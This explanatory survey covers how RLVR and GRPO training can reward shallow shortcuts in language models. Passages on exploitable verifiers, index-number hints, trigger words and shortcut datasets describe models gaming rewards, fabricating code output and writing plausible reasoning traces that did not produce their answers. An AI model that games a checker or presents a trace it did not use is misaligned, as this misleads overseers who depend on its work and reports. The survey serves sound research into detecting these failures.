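# Shallow heuristics and apparent reasoning in language models trained by reinforcement learning

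## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers and the idea of a shortcut

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The model writes a solution, and a program called the verifier checks it. For mathematics, the verifier compares the final answer with the known one, and for code, it runs the code against test cases. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to write what passed and less likely to write what failed. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) coined the name. It adapted reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second network trained on people's preferences scores each response, by replacing that network with a verification function.

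Models trained this way write a long passage, called the trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The trace often looks like a careful student's scratch paper, with equations, trial cases and remarks such as "wait" after which the calculation starts again. It may look much the same whether the model reasons and checks its work or gets an answer accepted through a shortcut, such as reacting to a keyword, copying a hint or recalling an answer from its training data.

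### One training step

Suppose a school orders 24 boxes of pens with 17 pens in each. How many pens is that in total? The answer is 408.

The most common RLVR algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It starts by sampling a group of traces for the same problem. Sampling involves chance, so the traces differ. Suppose there are eight:

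- One trace splits the product into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and adds these to get 408.
- Another has 17 × 20 = 320 and 17 × 4 = 88. Both products are wrong, but the errors cancel and the sum is again 408.
- A third treats the word "altogether" as a sign to add, and ends with 24 + 17 = 41.
- The other five contain various slips and end on wrong numbers such as 398.

The verifier compares only the final number with 408, so the two traces that end there get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. This is an outcome reward: it depends on the answer and on nothing before it. GRPO converts each reward into an "advantage", which measures how far a trace did better or worse than its group:

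A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the trace's reward, m is the group's mean reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight traces are correct, m is 0.25 and s is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct trace then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong trace has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.43, about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the network to make the tokens in correct traces more probable in their context and the tokens in wrong traces less probable. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move these probabilities.

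The division by s gives rare successes a large weight. A single correct trace in a group of sixteen would have an advantage of +3.87. If all the traces succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. (The version of the formula in *Structure Over Scale* (2026) has a small constant next to s, which avoids a division by zero in that case.)

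Every token in a trace receives the same advantage, and this is the detail that matters most for shortcuts. The false step "17 × 20 = 320" is reinforced as much as the true step "17 × 20 = 340", because both traces ended on 408. *VeriGate* (2026) describes this outcome-only design as GRPO's main weakness on hard reasoning problems. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which a second model scores each step, and a good scorer would give the true step a higher score than the false one. The scorer is itself a neural network, though, and the model in training can learn to exploit its mistakes. A verifier that only compares final answers is much harder to fool, but it does not check the steps.

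The harm depends on the kind of error. Over thousands of problems, an error such as 17 × 20 = 320 will mostly lead to wrong answers, so training will gradually remove it. But training doesn't penalize a bad rule that happens to give right answers on all the training problems.

### Why the self-checks looked like reasoning

GRPO became widely known through the Chinese company DeepSeek, which described two models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To train the more instructive one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company applied reinforcement learning to a base model, which had been trained only to continue text, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning and the answer between the required tags, and neither part was based on the content of the reasoning.

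Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait" and "verify" became several times as frequent. DeepSeek published one example from an intermediate version of the model, on a problem about the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides twice, reaches a fourth-degree equation, then breaks off and writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts again from the original equation.

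People understandably took this for reasoning. Self-checks became more common as accuracy rose, even though nobody had shown the model how to check its work during this stage and the reward did not depend on checks. The obvious explanation is that checks catch errors, so traces with checks end on the right answer more often, and training therefore reinforces checking. DeepSeek's own account is close to this.

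The explanation may well be partly right, but it does not follow from the facts given. GRPO raises the probability of any text that tends to accompany right answers, whether or not that text helped to produce them. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already produced "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" when given 500 competition-style problems before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reports that the pretraining text contained a significant volume of reasoning traces, and that some of its web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning could therefore have amplified phrases the base model already used, but this does not establish whether the model was also doing the work that normally goes with them.

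The algorithm is another reason growing length is a poor sign of deeper reasoning. The GRPO objective, as defined in *DeepSeekMath*, divides each trace's contribution by its number of tokens. In the pens example, a wrong trace of 100 tokens would receive a penalty of about 0.0058 per token and a wrong trace of 1,000 tokens only 0.00058, so longer wrong answers are penalized less per token. Liu and colleagues argue that this accounts for some of the growth in length that others had read as a sign of emerging reflection. When they removed the divisions by length and by s, wrong responses stopped getting longer and longer. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which compares such training across many base models, likewise reports that for most Qwen2.5 models, responses lengthened with no rise in self-reflection.

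### Shortcut learning

Researchers had found systems that score well for the wrong reasons long before RLVR. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) gives a good example. One of the systems it examines, Neural Programmer, answered questions about Wikipedia tables by choosing a short series of operations, such as "take the first row" or "find the maximum". Its developers trained it only on final answers, without showing it the correct operations, so it loosely resembles today's reasoning models.

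Mudrakarta and colleagues measured how much each word of a question contributed to the system's choices. Words with little meaning often mattered more than the nouns. For example, "not" tended to trigger the operations "next", "last" and "min". They then built empty phrases from such words, such as "in not a lot of words", and attached them to the beginning or end of the questions. The phrases didn't change the questions' meaning, but accuracy fell from 33.5% to 3.3%.

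That last figure combines four phrases, each in both positions, so it applies to an attacker who can pick whichever works. A single phrase in one position left accuracy between 10.0% and 23.5%. Two control phrases without trigger words, "Please answer" and "do you know", together lowered accuracy only to 27.1%. Extra words alone therefore lowered accuracy somewhat, but most of the drop came from the particular words the system had learned to rely on.

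The same system correctly answered "which nation earned the most gold medals" partly by choosing the operation "first", which selects the first row. This worked because the table happened to list nations in order of gold medals. On altered copies of the tables, the system's overall accuracy was 23%.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many such cases under the name "shortcut learning". Parts of the idea already had names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ in some systematic way. One example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the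 top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing once stars and moons could appear anywhere.

Position is a spurious feature here, meaning that it goes with the right answer in some data but does not determine it. The network could not have learned from the training pictures that its makers intended it to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues see the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where the flaw is in the reward instead of the data. Their example is a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. They also propose a rule, modeled on one from animal psychology, against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut adequately explains the result. The word "adequately" matters because they accept that networks can acquire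 such abilities.

### Three claims that often go under one name

The star-and-moon network gives one label and nothing else. A reasoning model gives an answer and a thousand words leading up to it, so one can now also ask whether those words had any part in producing the answer. Discussions of shortcuts in reasoning models tend to fold this question into the older ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, for example, define shortcut reasoning as behaviour in which a model exploits hints or loopholes to reach its answer, does not faithfully reason step by step, and still writes a plausible trace. At least three claims are at work here:

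- The output satisfies the verifier without doing the task.
- The answer follows a cue in the input.
- The model writes the trace but does not use it.

Each can hold without the other two, and the pens problem is enough to show it.

Suppose the verifier has a bug and accepts any multiple of 5 as well as the right answer, a loophole that Zhang and colleagues built into one of their training set-ups. A model trained against it might compute 408 correctly, round it to 410 and submit that, and the verifier would accept the wrong answer. But the question contained no cue, and the model relied on its trace, since it needed 408 to get to 410.

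Now take the trace that ended on 41. Its answer follows a cue, the word "altogether". The sum 24 + 17 is worked out in the trace, and the answer depends on it. The verifier rejects the result, so nothing has slipped past it. (If most training problems with "altogether" had been additions, the same habit would have earned rewards there. That is how a model could come by it, and one reason why people run the claims together.)

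Finally, a strong model may be able to multiply 24 by 17 in its internal computation before it writes any tokens. It then writes out the long multiplication, because training has favoured such text, and gives 408. It would still answer 408 if someone inserted an error into the written steps. The model doesn't use those steps to get its answer, but it still does the multiplication instead of following a cue.

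All three claims can be true of the same model. In another of Zhang and colleagues' set-ups, the number printed as the question's index was always the correct answer. A model that reads off this number and then writes a derivation that leads to it fits all three claims.

The claims differ, so they need different evidence. One can test whether an output passed without doing the task by scoring it again with a better verifier, as Zhang and colleagues do for the multiples of 5. This is a clean comparison because only the scoring changes. But any verifier that checks only the answer will still pass the trace with 320 and 88, as well as a model that saw this problem in its training data and recalls 408. Someone has to inspect the steps to detect the first case. Changing the numbers, say to 19 pens per box, and checking whether the answer changes to 456 helps detect the second.

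To test whether a model relies on a cue, researchers can change the input without changing the task, for example by removing a hint, rewording the question or reordering a table. Zhang and colleagues label a response as a shortcut if the model answers correctly with the hint and incorrectly without it. This test is noisy for a single pair of responses, because a model that ignores the hint and solves the problem half the time will still show that pattern in a quarter of pairs. Repeated sampling reduces the noise. A hint that points to a wrong answer provides even stronger evidence if the model gives that answer, because the model would rarely reach it by chance.

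The most direct way to test whether a model uses its trace is to alter or cut the trace and see whether the answer changes. A less direct way is to measure how early the model settles on an answer. Zhang and colleagues stop the trace after each step and estimate how confident the model already is in an answer. On mathematics problems with the index hint, one such estimate, the probability of the correct answer, separated shortcut responses from the rest with a score of 0.947, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the multiples-of-5 verifier, the same estimate scored 0.100, far worse than chance, because the model was no longer settling on the correct answer. Other estimates, which track whatever answer the model is settling on, did well in both settings. However, a model can be confident from the start either because it has read a hint or because it finds the problem easy, as it might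 with 24 × 17.

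## Theory: when an answer-only reward favours sound reasoning

GRPO gives a false step as much credit as a true one when the traces containing them both end on the correct answer, 408. Training on answers alone could still favour true steps on average, because traces with false steps end on 408 less often. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem based on this idea in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, but it requires a condition that a good enough shortcut can break.

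### The condition

Take all the traces a model might write for one problem and divide them into sound ones, whose reasoning is correct, and unsound ones. Let p be the share of sound traces. Let a be the probability that a sound trace ends on the right answer, and b the probability that an unsound one does. (Wen and colleagues write these as p_c, α and β.) The mean reward is then

m = pa + (1 − p)b

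A sound trace earns a on average and an unsound one earns b. Their distances from the mean are

a − m = (1 − p)(a − b)

b − m = −p(a − b)

GRPO divides both by the standard deviation s, which here equals √(m(1 − m)). This changes the size of the advantages but not their signs. If a is greater than b, sound traces have a positive advantage on average and unsound ones a negative advantage, so training should raise p.

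Wen and colleagues assume that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than incorrect reasoning does (a > b), and call this the "Logic Prior". They argue that pretraining has already given the model enough knowledge and logic for this to hold. They also assume that the group of sampled responses is large and contains both right and wrong answers.

Suppose sound traces reach the correct answer with probability *a* = 0.9, unsound ones with probability *b* = 0.3, and half the traces are sound. The mean reward is 0.6, so sound traces average 0.3 above it and unsound ones 0.3 below. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, *s*, gives average advantages of about +0.61 and −0.61. Sound traces are favoured even if the model rarely produces them at the start. If only a tenth are sound, the mean is 0.36 and sound traces average 0.54 above it. Wen and colleagues expect the shift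 towards sound reasoning to speed up as *a* rises and *b* falls during training.

Now suppose careful work has a success rate of only 0.7, because mistakes are more likely in long calculations, while a shortcut gives the right answer on 0.9 of the training problems. With p = 0.5, the mean is 0.8. The shortcut is 0.1 above it and careful work 0.1 below, so GRPO reinforces the shortcut. As careful work becomes rarer, its disadvantage grows. Once it makes up only a tenth of the traces, the mean is 0.88 and careful work is 0.18 below it. GRPO therefore reinforces whichever kind of trace succeeds more often, whether or not its reasoning is sound.

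Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail, since a base model may have biases or false beliefs that happen to lead to right answers. They conjecture that this explains the poor readability and mixed languages of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces.

How easily the condition fails depends on what "sound" means. Wen and colleagues count a trace as correct only if it sets out accurate logic that leads to the true answer. By that standard, a careful calculation with a slip in it is unsound, a is close to 1, and a shortcut can hardly do better. But the theorem then says less about shortcuts, because b averages over shortcuts and honest slips together. Consider this mixture:

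- 40% of traces are sound and succeed 95% of the time.
- 40% contain slips and succeed 10% of the time.
- 20% use a shortcut and succeed 90% of the time.

Unsound traces succeed about 37% of the time overall, so the condition holds comfortably. The mean reward is 0.60, with the shortcut 0.30 above it and sound reasoning 0.35 above it. GRPO would at first reinforce both, making slips less common. Once slips become rare, the mean rises past 0.9 and the shortcut starts to become less common too. If the shortcut works on every training problem, though, its reward never falls below the mean.

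### Credit for single steps

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, make a similar argument about individual steps. In their simplified model, a trace is a series of choices among fixed operations. For each operation at each step, they compare two probabilities:

ρ = P(success if the model chooses the operation) / P(success if it does not)

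Training reinforces the operation if ρ is above 1 and suppresses it if ρ is below 1. When the correct operations have a clear enough advantage throughout, training reaches the correct sequence, and the number of updates needed grows with the square of the sequence's length. Without that advantage, training can converge on a wrong sequence.

The ratio depends on the model as well as the problem, because a good step helps only if the model can complete the remaining steps. Splitting 24 × 17 into 20 × 17 and 4 × 17 helps a model that can calculate both products and add them. A model that usually gets the products wrong may do better by guessing, and training would then make it less likely to use the right method.

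*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that rewarding only the final answer can produce real step-by-step work. The task is a puzzle with two chains of linked points, in which the model is given a starting point and must name the end of that point's chain. A very simple transformer (the type of network behind language models) learns to follow the chain link by link, provided that enough training examples start near the end. Without them, the model makes almost no progress, even after exponentially long training.

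The puzzle was chosen because, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can reliably solve it in a single step. The proof therefore covers a case in which a model can't reliably reach the right answer if it skips the intermediate steps. There is no such guarantee for school word problems.

### Whether training goes beyond the base model

The theorem concerns the mix of traces that a model already produces. If p is zero, there are no sound traces to reinforce. The theorem is therefore compatible with the argument by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, that RLVR mostly reweights what the base model can already do.

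Their main measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If c of n responses to a problem are correct, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. Yue and colleagues found that trained models win when k is small, but that their base models catch up and overtake them when k reaches the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The problems that a trained model could solve on AIME 2024 were nearly a subset of those its base model could solve.

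They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's responses, though they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's traces, did raise performance at every k.

One objection is that many tries allow many lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would answer about 64% of the problems correctly at least once in 1,024 tries. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) raises this objection and proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a set proportion of responses is correct. This changes how some training methods rank.

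Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They took the hardest problems the base model had solved and read the traces that reached the correct answer. They found at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and for 5 of 6 from AIME 2024. They found the same crossover in programming, where a guess will rarely pass a set of tests. The samples they read are small, but guessing alone is a poor explanation of their results.

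Later papers differ on how general the loss at high k is. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. If one trace in fifty is correct, a group of eight will contain no correct trace 85% of the time, so training can converge on another approach before the model produces a correct trace. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning capacity beyond that of its base model.

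Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that a one-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. The pass@256 rise is about three problems out of 128, and the earliest checkpoint had already been trained for 200 steps, so this is weak evidence about the base model.

### Counting only the traces that pass inspection

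Wen and colleagues responded to Yue and colleagues with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@k. It uses the same formula as pass@k, but c now counts only responses with a right answer and a trace that a second language model judges to be correct. One of their examples, an AIME problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola, shows why this might matter. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, wrongly assumed that the rhombus must be a square and made a further error about where its diagonals meet, but still reached the right answer, 480.

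They compared this base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another team had trained from it using a variant of GRPO. On plain pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to k = 1,024. The difference was smaller on two easier benchmarks, and Minerva showed no improvement. When the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's traces, further RLVR in mathematics did not clearly improve results at high k, even on CoT-Pass@k. In programming, two models that started this way did improve on plain pass@k.

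Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training and had the judge read traces during training. After 400 steps, the model gave the right answer almost every time on most of the training questions it had mastered. Yet for the median of these questions, the judge approved only about 70% of the traces with right answers. GRPO cannot fix the rest, because when every answer in a group is right, the advantages are all zero and the model has nothing to learn from.

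All of this depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Wen and colleagues ran it three times per trace and checked some of its verdicts by hand. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested it and two larger judges more systematically. They made several altered copies of each of 720 solutions with correct answers. The table shows the share of solutions each judge accepted.

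| Judge | Unaltered | One number changed mid-trace | Only the final answer changed | Same wrong answer throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues' judge | 90% | 92% | 71% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6 | 98% | 98% | 34% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 93% | 93% | 18% | 25% |

A wrong number in the middle of a trace had no measurable effect on any of the judges. The two larger judges rejected most wrong final answers, but accepted them more often when the trace agreed with them. The judge that Wen and colleagues used accepted most wrong answers either way.

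Taşaltı and colleagues also measured the difference between CoT-Pass@64 and plain pass@64. With Qwen3.6 as judge, it averaged 19.7 points for Qwen2.5-generation models and 4.1 for newer ones.

This makes the measure less reliable but does not entirely overturn the original result. Qwen3.6 rejected nearly 40% of the older models' right-answer traces, so it was not approving every trace with a right answer. Qwen2.5-32B belongs to that older generation, and mistaking a rhombus for a square is a much larger error than one altered number in a long trace, which a lenient reader might overlook. The lead on AIME probably reflects fewer gross errors after training, but it can't show that the approved traces are sound. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) points out that even a sound trace may not be one that the answer depends on.

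### When the verifier makes mistakes

The theorem also assumes that the verifier marks answers correctly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifiers that sometimes make mistakes. Rule-based answer checkers mostly reject right answers (false negatives), for example by failing to match 0.5 with 1/2. Model-based verifiers more often accept wrong answers (false positives), and they can respond to surface wording instead of correctness.

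Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. If errors strike at random, their effect depends on

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

Suppose sound traces reach the correct answer with probability a and unsound traces with probability b. Random errors in the reward shrink the gap between their average rewards from a − b to J(a − b), where J is 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7, so if a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, the gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.42. Learning slows, but sound traces still earn more reward on average as long as J is positive. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct.

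The same formula gives another way to read the theorem. Gupta and Joshi note that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a right answer from flawed steps is a false positive. The false-positive rate is then b, and the false-negative rate, the share of sound traces that end on a wrong answer, is 1 − a. J is therefore 1 − b − (1 − a) = a − b, and Wen and colleagues' condition is that J is positive. Checking the answer is thus a noisy test of the reasoning, but the noise is systematic. Some kinds of unsound trace succeed much more often than others, and a model can learn to produce those.

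In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a verifier that also accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it in front of mostly correct working, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi's figures. When it was "python", the models began to write code and make up its output, and accuracy collapsed to 0.6%. With a correct verifier, accuracy reached 85.6%.

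The results across many trigger phrases were largely explained by how often the model used the phrase at the start and whether responses containing it were better or worse than average by a correct verifier's standard. Phrases that went with bad responses led to collapse if they were common and disappeared if they were rare.

A verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well training went. Accuracy levelled off with a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer. A verifier that accepted them on only one side made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

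The model's prior, meaning what it already tends to write, affects whether it finds an exploitable error. In another study in the review, the experimenters first trained six models on traces, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while the others, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all. The prior can even outweigh the reward signal, since random rewards have raised some Qwen models' scores. It is hard to know how far such results generalize, because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used a Qwen model.

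When training stops at a fixed point, slower learning leads to a lower final score. A penalty for moving away from the starting model can make that loss permanent. In one study with both constraints, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, although the lack of a clipping rule may explain part of the drop.

More training does not reliably correct for an exploitable error. Egashira and colleagues had more success using a correct verifier on some of the training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to undo most of the harm where accuracy had levelled off, but preventing a collapse took one step in two. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

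## Training experiments in which a shortcut was available

A model can learn a shortcut even when the verifier never makes a mistake, because the final answer is often easier to get than the full solution. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) studied this with two puzzles. Each problem had exactly one best solution, so a program could check the whole solution as well as the model's numerical answer.

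### Right numbers and wrong solutions

In the first puzzle, activity scheduling, the model must fit in as many activities as possible without overlaps. This is one of the problems:

| Activity | Time |
|---|---|
| 1 | from 6:09 to 7:24 |
| 2 | from 7:13 to 8:23 |
| 3 | from 7:29 to 9:28 |
| 4 | from 8:24 to 10:18 |
| 5 | from 4:48 to 6:14 |

The standard method is to sort the activities by end time, then go down the list and take each one that doesn't overlap with those already taken. The sorted order here is 5, 1, 2, 3, 4. The method takes activity 5, skips 1 because it starts before 5 ends, takes 2, skips 3 and takes 4. The best schedule is therefore 5, 2, 4, so the answer is 3 activities.

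The second puzzle asks for the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which is the largest set of entries whose values rise when read in order. In the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, this is the last three entries, so the answer is again 3. A reliable method works through the list and finds, for each entry, the longest rising sequence that ends there. A rule that takes much less computation is to count the longest unbroken run of rising entries. That also gives 3 here, but inserting 900 after 335 changes the rule's answer to 2, while the right answer is still 3.

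Alam and Rastogi trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters, and tested it on lists of lengths that did not occur in training. At first they rewarded only the number. To score the results, they sampled 256 responses to each test problem and took the most common answer. (Pass@256 would have been useless for the scheduling number, because the untrained model hit nearly every answer at least once.)

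On scheduling, this majority vote gave the right number for about 24% of problems before training and 68% after. It gave the exact schedule for 0.4% before and 34% after, so the model also learned something about making schedules from a reward for the number alone. On subsequences, only the accuracy of the number improved.

In the subsequence training, the model stopped writing a reasoning trace within a few updates and gave only short final answers. When Alam and Rastogi reserved a tenth of the reward for the required format, which included a reasoning section, the traces stayed close to their original length. Nearly all of them contained Python code, compared with 35% before training, but the model did not work through the code to get its answer. The models trained with and without this format reward ended up about equally accurate, which suggests that the long traces contributed little.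 The evidence is indirect because it compares the average accuracy of two models, not one model's answers with and without its trace.

To find out how the models reached their answers, Alam and Rastogi used a random forest, a standard statistical method, to predict each model's answer from features of the list. These included the list's length, its longest run of rises and the results of several approximate methods. They measured the fit on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The fit was −0.002 for the untrained model and 0.741 for the model trained only on the number. They took this as a sign that training amplifies heuristics.

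The right answer is closely related to these features, so the answers of a model that solved every problem would also be predictable from them. Models trained to name the right entries scored 0.781 and 0.841, in the same range. The answers had become systematic, but either a shortcut or a sound method could produce such a score.

Those other models came from rewards for the sequence. One reward paid 1 for the exact sequence and 0 for anything else. The other gave partial credit:

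reward = m / L − 0.1 (if the sequence has the wrong length), but never below 0

Here L is the length of the correct sequence and m is the number of entries the model gets right before its first mistake. On the scheduling problem above, the answer "5, 2, 3" would earn 2/3 (0.67) and "5, 2" would earn 0.57.

With either reward, the majority vote was exactly correct on just over 70% of the scheduling problems. On subsequences, majority-vote accuracy on the exact sequence rose from about 8% to 42% with the all-or-nothing reward and 40% with partial credit. Accuracy on the number rose from 58% to 63% and 70%, respectively.

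A rule that only estimates the length can't score well under these rewards, because there are ten ways to choose three entries from five and 4,368 ways to choose five from sixteen. The trained models still got most of the subsequences wrong.

### The "sorted" preface

The trained models' scheduling responses often begin with a list of activities labeled as sorted, which looks like the first step of the standard method. With the sequence rewards, this list matched the true sorted order only about 2% of the time, although the final schedules were often right. Alam and Rastogi conclude that the list is superficial and does not reliably determine the schedule.

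The mismatch is suggestive, but the two percentages make it look like stronger evidence than it is. The scoring counts a missing or incomplete list as wrong, while the majority vote over 256 responses reduces the effect of individual mistakes in the schedules. A wrong list can also still lead to the right schedule. In the problem above, swapping activities 1 and 2 in the sorted order, or 3 and 4, still gives the schedule 5, 2, 4, while swapping 5 and 1, or 2 and 3, gives a schedule with only two activities. A model could therefore sort imperfectly, use its list and still be right fairly often.

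The ordering did improve with training. The longest stretch of activities that a response listed in the true order covered 24% of the full list before training and 52% after training on exact sequences. Alam and Rastogi did not try the direct test of rearranging the list in the trace to see whether the schedule changes.

When they rewarded only the sorting step, accuracy fell to almost zero, because the model wrote out a sorted list and never removed the overlaps. Adding this reward to the rewards for the number and the sequence gave no improvement over the sequence reward alone. They also tried rewarding sorting first and the number afterwards. The model recovered after 10 updates of sorting, but after 30 it never improved, even on the training problems. A model can thus learn to earn a reward for one step of a method without solving the problem.

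### Cues that affect which tool a model uses

In the puzzle experiments, researchers had to infer the shortcut from the answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead planted a cue that they could add or remove. They trained the same Qwen model to answer questions using two tools, a web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems.

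In one run, every factual question began with a tag containing "WEB_INDEX_742" and no mathematics problem did. The tag has no bearing on whether a search would help. During training, though, a model that searches whenever the tag appears earns the same rewards as one that searches whenever the question is factual. The star-and-moon network's training left the same ambiguity between position and shape.

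The test put the tag on mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the trained model searched the web for 40.1% of the problems with the tag and 0.9% of the same problems without it. On DeepMath, a harder set, it searched for 22.6% with the tag and 2.7% without. Accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so accuracy alone would barely have revealed the unnecessary searches. The model can search, ignore the results and still solve the problem, and an outcome reward does not penalize the search.

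A second cue was an instruction to put the final answer between "answer" tags. Yang and colleagues varied how reliably this cue went with factual questions:

| Share of cued training questions that were factual | Extra searches on DeepMath (points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
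| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect largely disappears below 80%. Yang and colleagues did only one training run per setting, so the exact point where it drops may be partly due to chance.

The reverse experiment failed to produce a shortcut. Attaching code-related tags to the mathematics problems did not make the model use Python noticeably more on the factual questions from the training source. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of progress with Python, which left no new habit for the tags to trigger. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% as the model learned to use search well, while accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%.

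The cue's meaning also mattered. When the researchers attached the code tags to factual questions, which the model did learn to answer, searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points. The evidence that competence mattered is weaker, because it comes from one task that the model learned and one that it did not.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues used a tool-necessity reward, which subtracted 0.5 points for each tool call that a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged unnecessary for answering the question. The trained model then searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics problems, with or without a cue, and remained about as accurate. They report the effect of this reward only on mathematics, where the ideal number of searches is close to zero, so a model that had become reluctant to search at all would do equally well.

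### Stories that a simple rule can answer

Shortcuts can also get into a dataset by accident. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found them in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. In a typical story, one character moves an object while another is out of the room, and the question is where the absent character thinks the object is.

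Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in four of the eight datasets they examined. They showed a language model some problems with their answers and asked it to suggest simple rules that might predict the answers. They then turned each rule into code, ran it on other problems, and counted it as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked for wording that hinted at the answer.

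ExploreToM was one of them. If a question asks which room something is in, naming the only room or the most prominent one in the story is right 98% of the time. These questions make up 58% of the dataset. For the other 42%, naming the last container mentioned is right 72% of the time. Together, the two rules score

0.58 × 0.98 + 0.42 × 0.72 = 0.87

without keeping track of anyone's beliefs. A third rule raises this to 91%.

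Zhong and colleagues trained models on ExploreToM and then tested them on another dataset, Hi-ToM. They used reinforcement learning with and without written reasoning, as well as supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the given answers. The results for the seven-billion-parameter model were:

| Training | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 94.3% | 35.3% |
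| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 96.1% | 34.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 95.8% | 34.2% |

All three methods raised the first score and lowered the second, so the problem is not limited to reinforcement learning. A language-model judge's score for the logic of the traces also fell during training, from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10, while its score for their faithfulness to the story rose from 3.2 to 9.8. Zhong and colleagues explain that a model with a shortcut writes little and does not need to invent events. Checking only for invented facts would therefore have suggested that the reasoning had improved.

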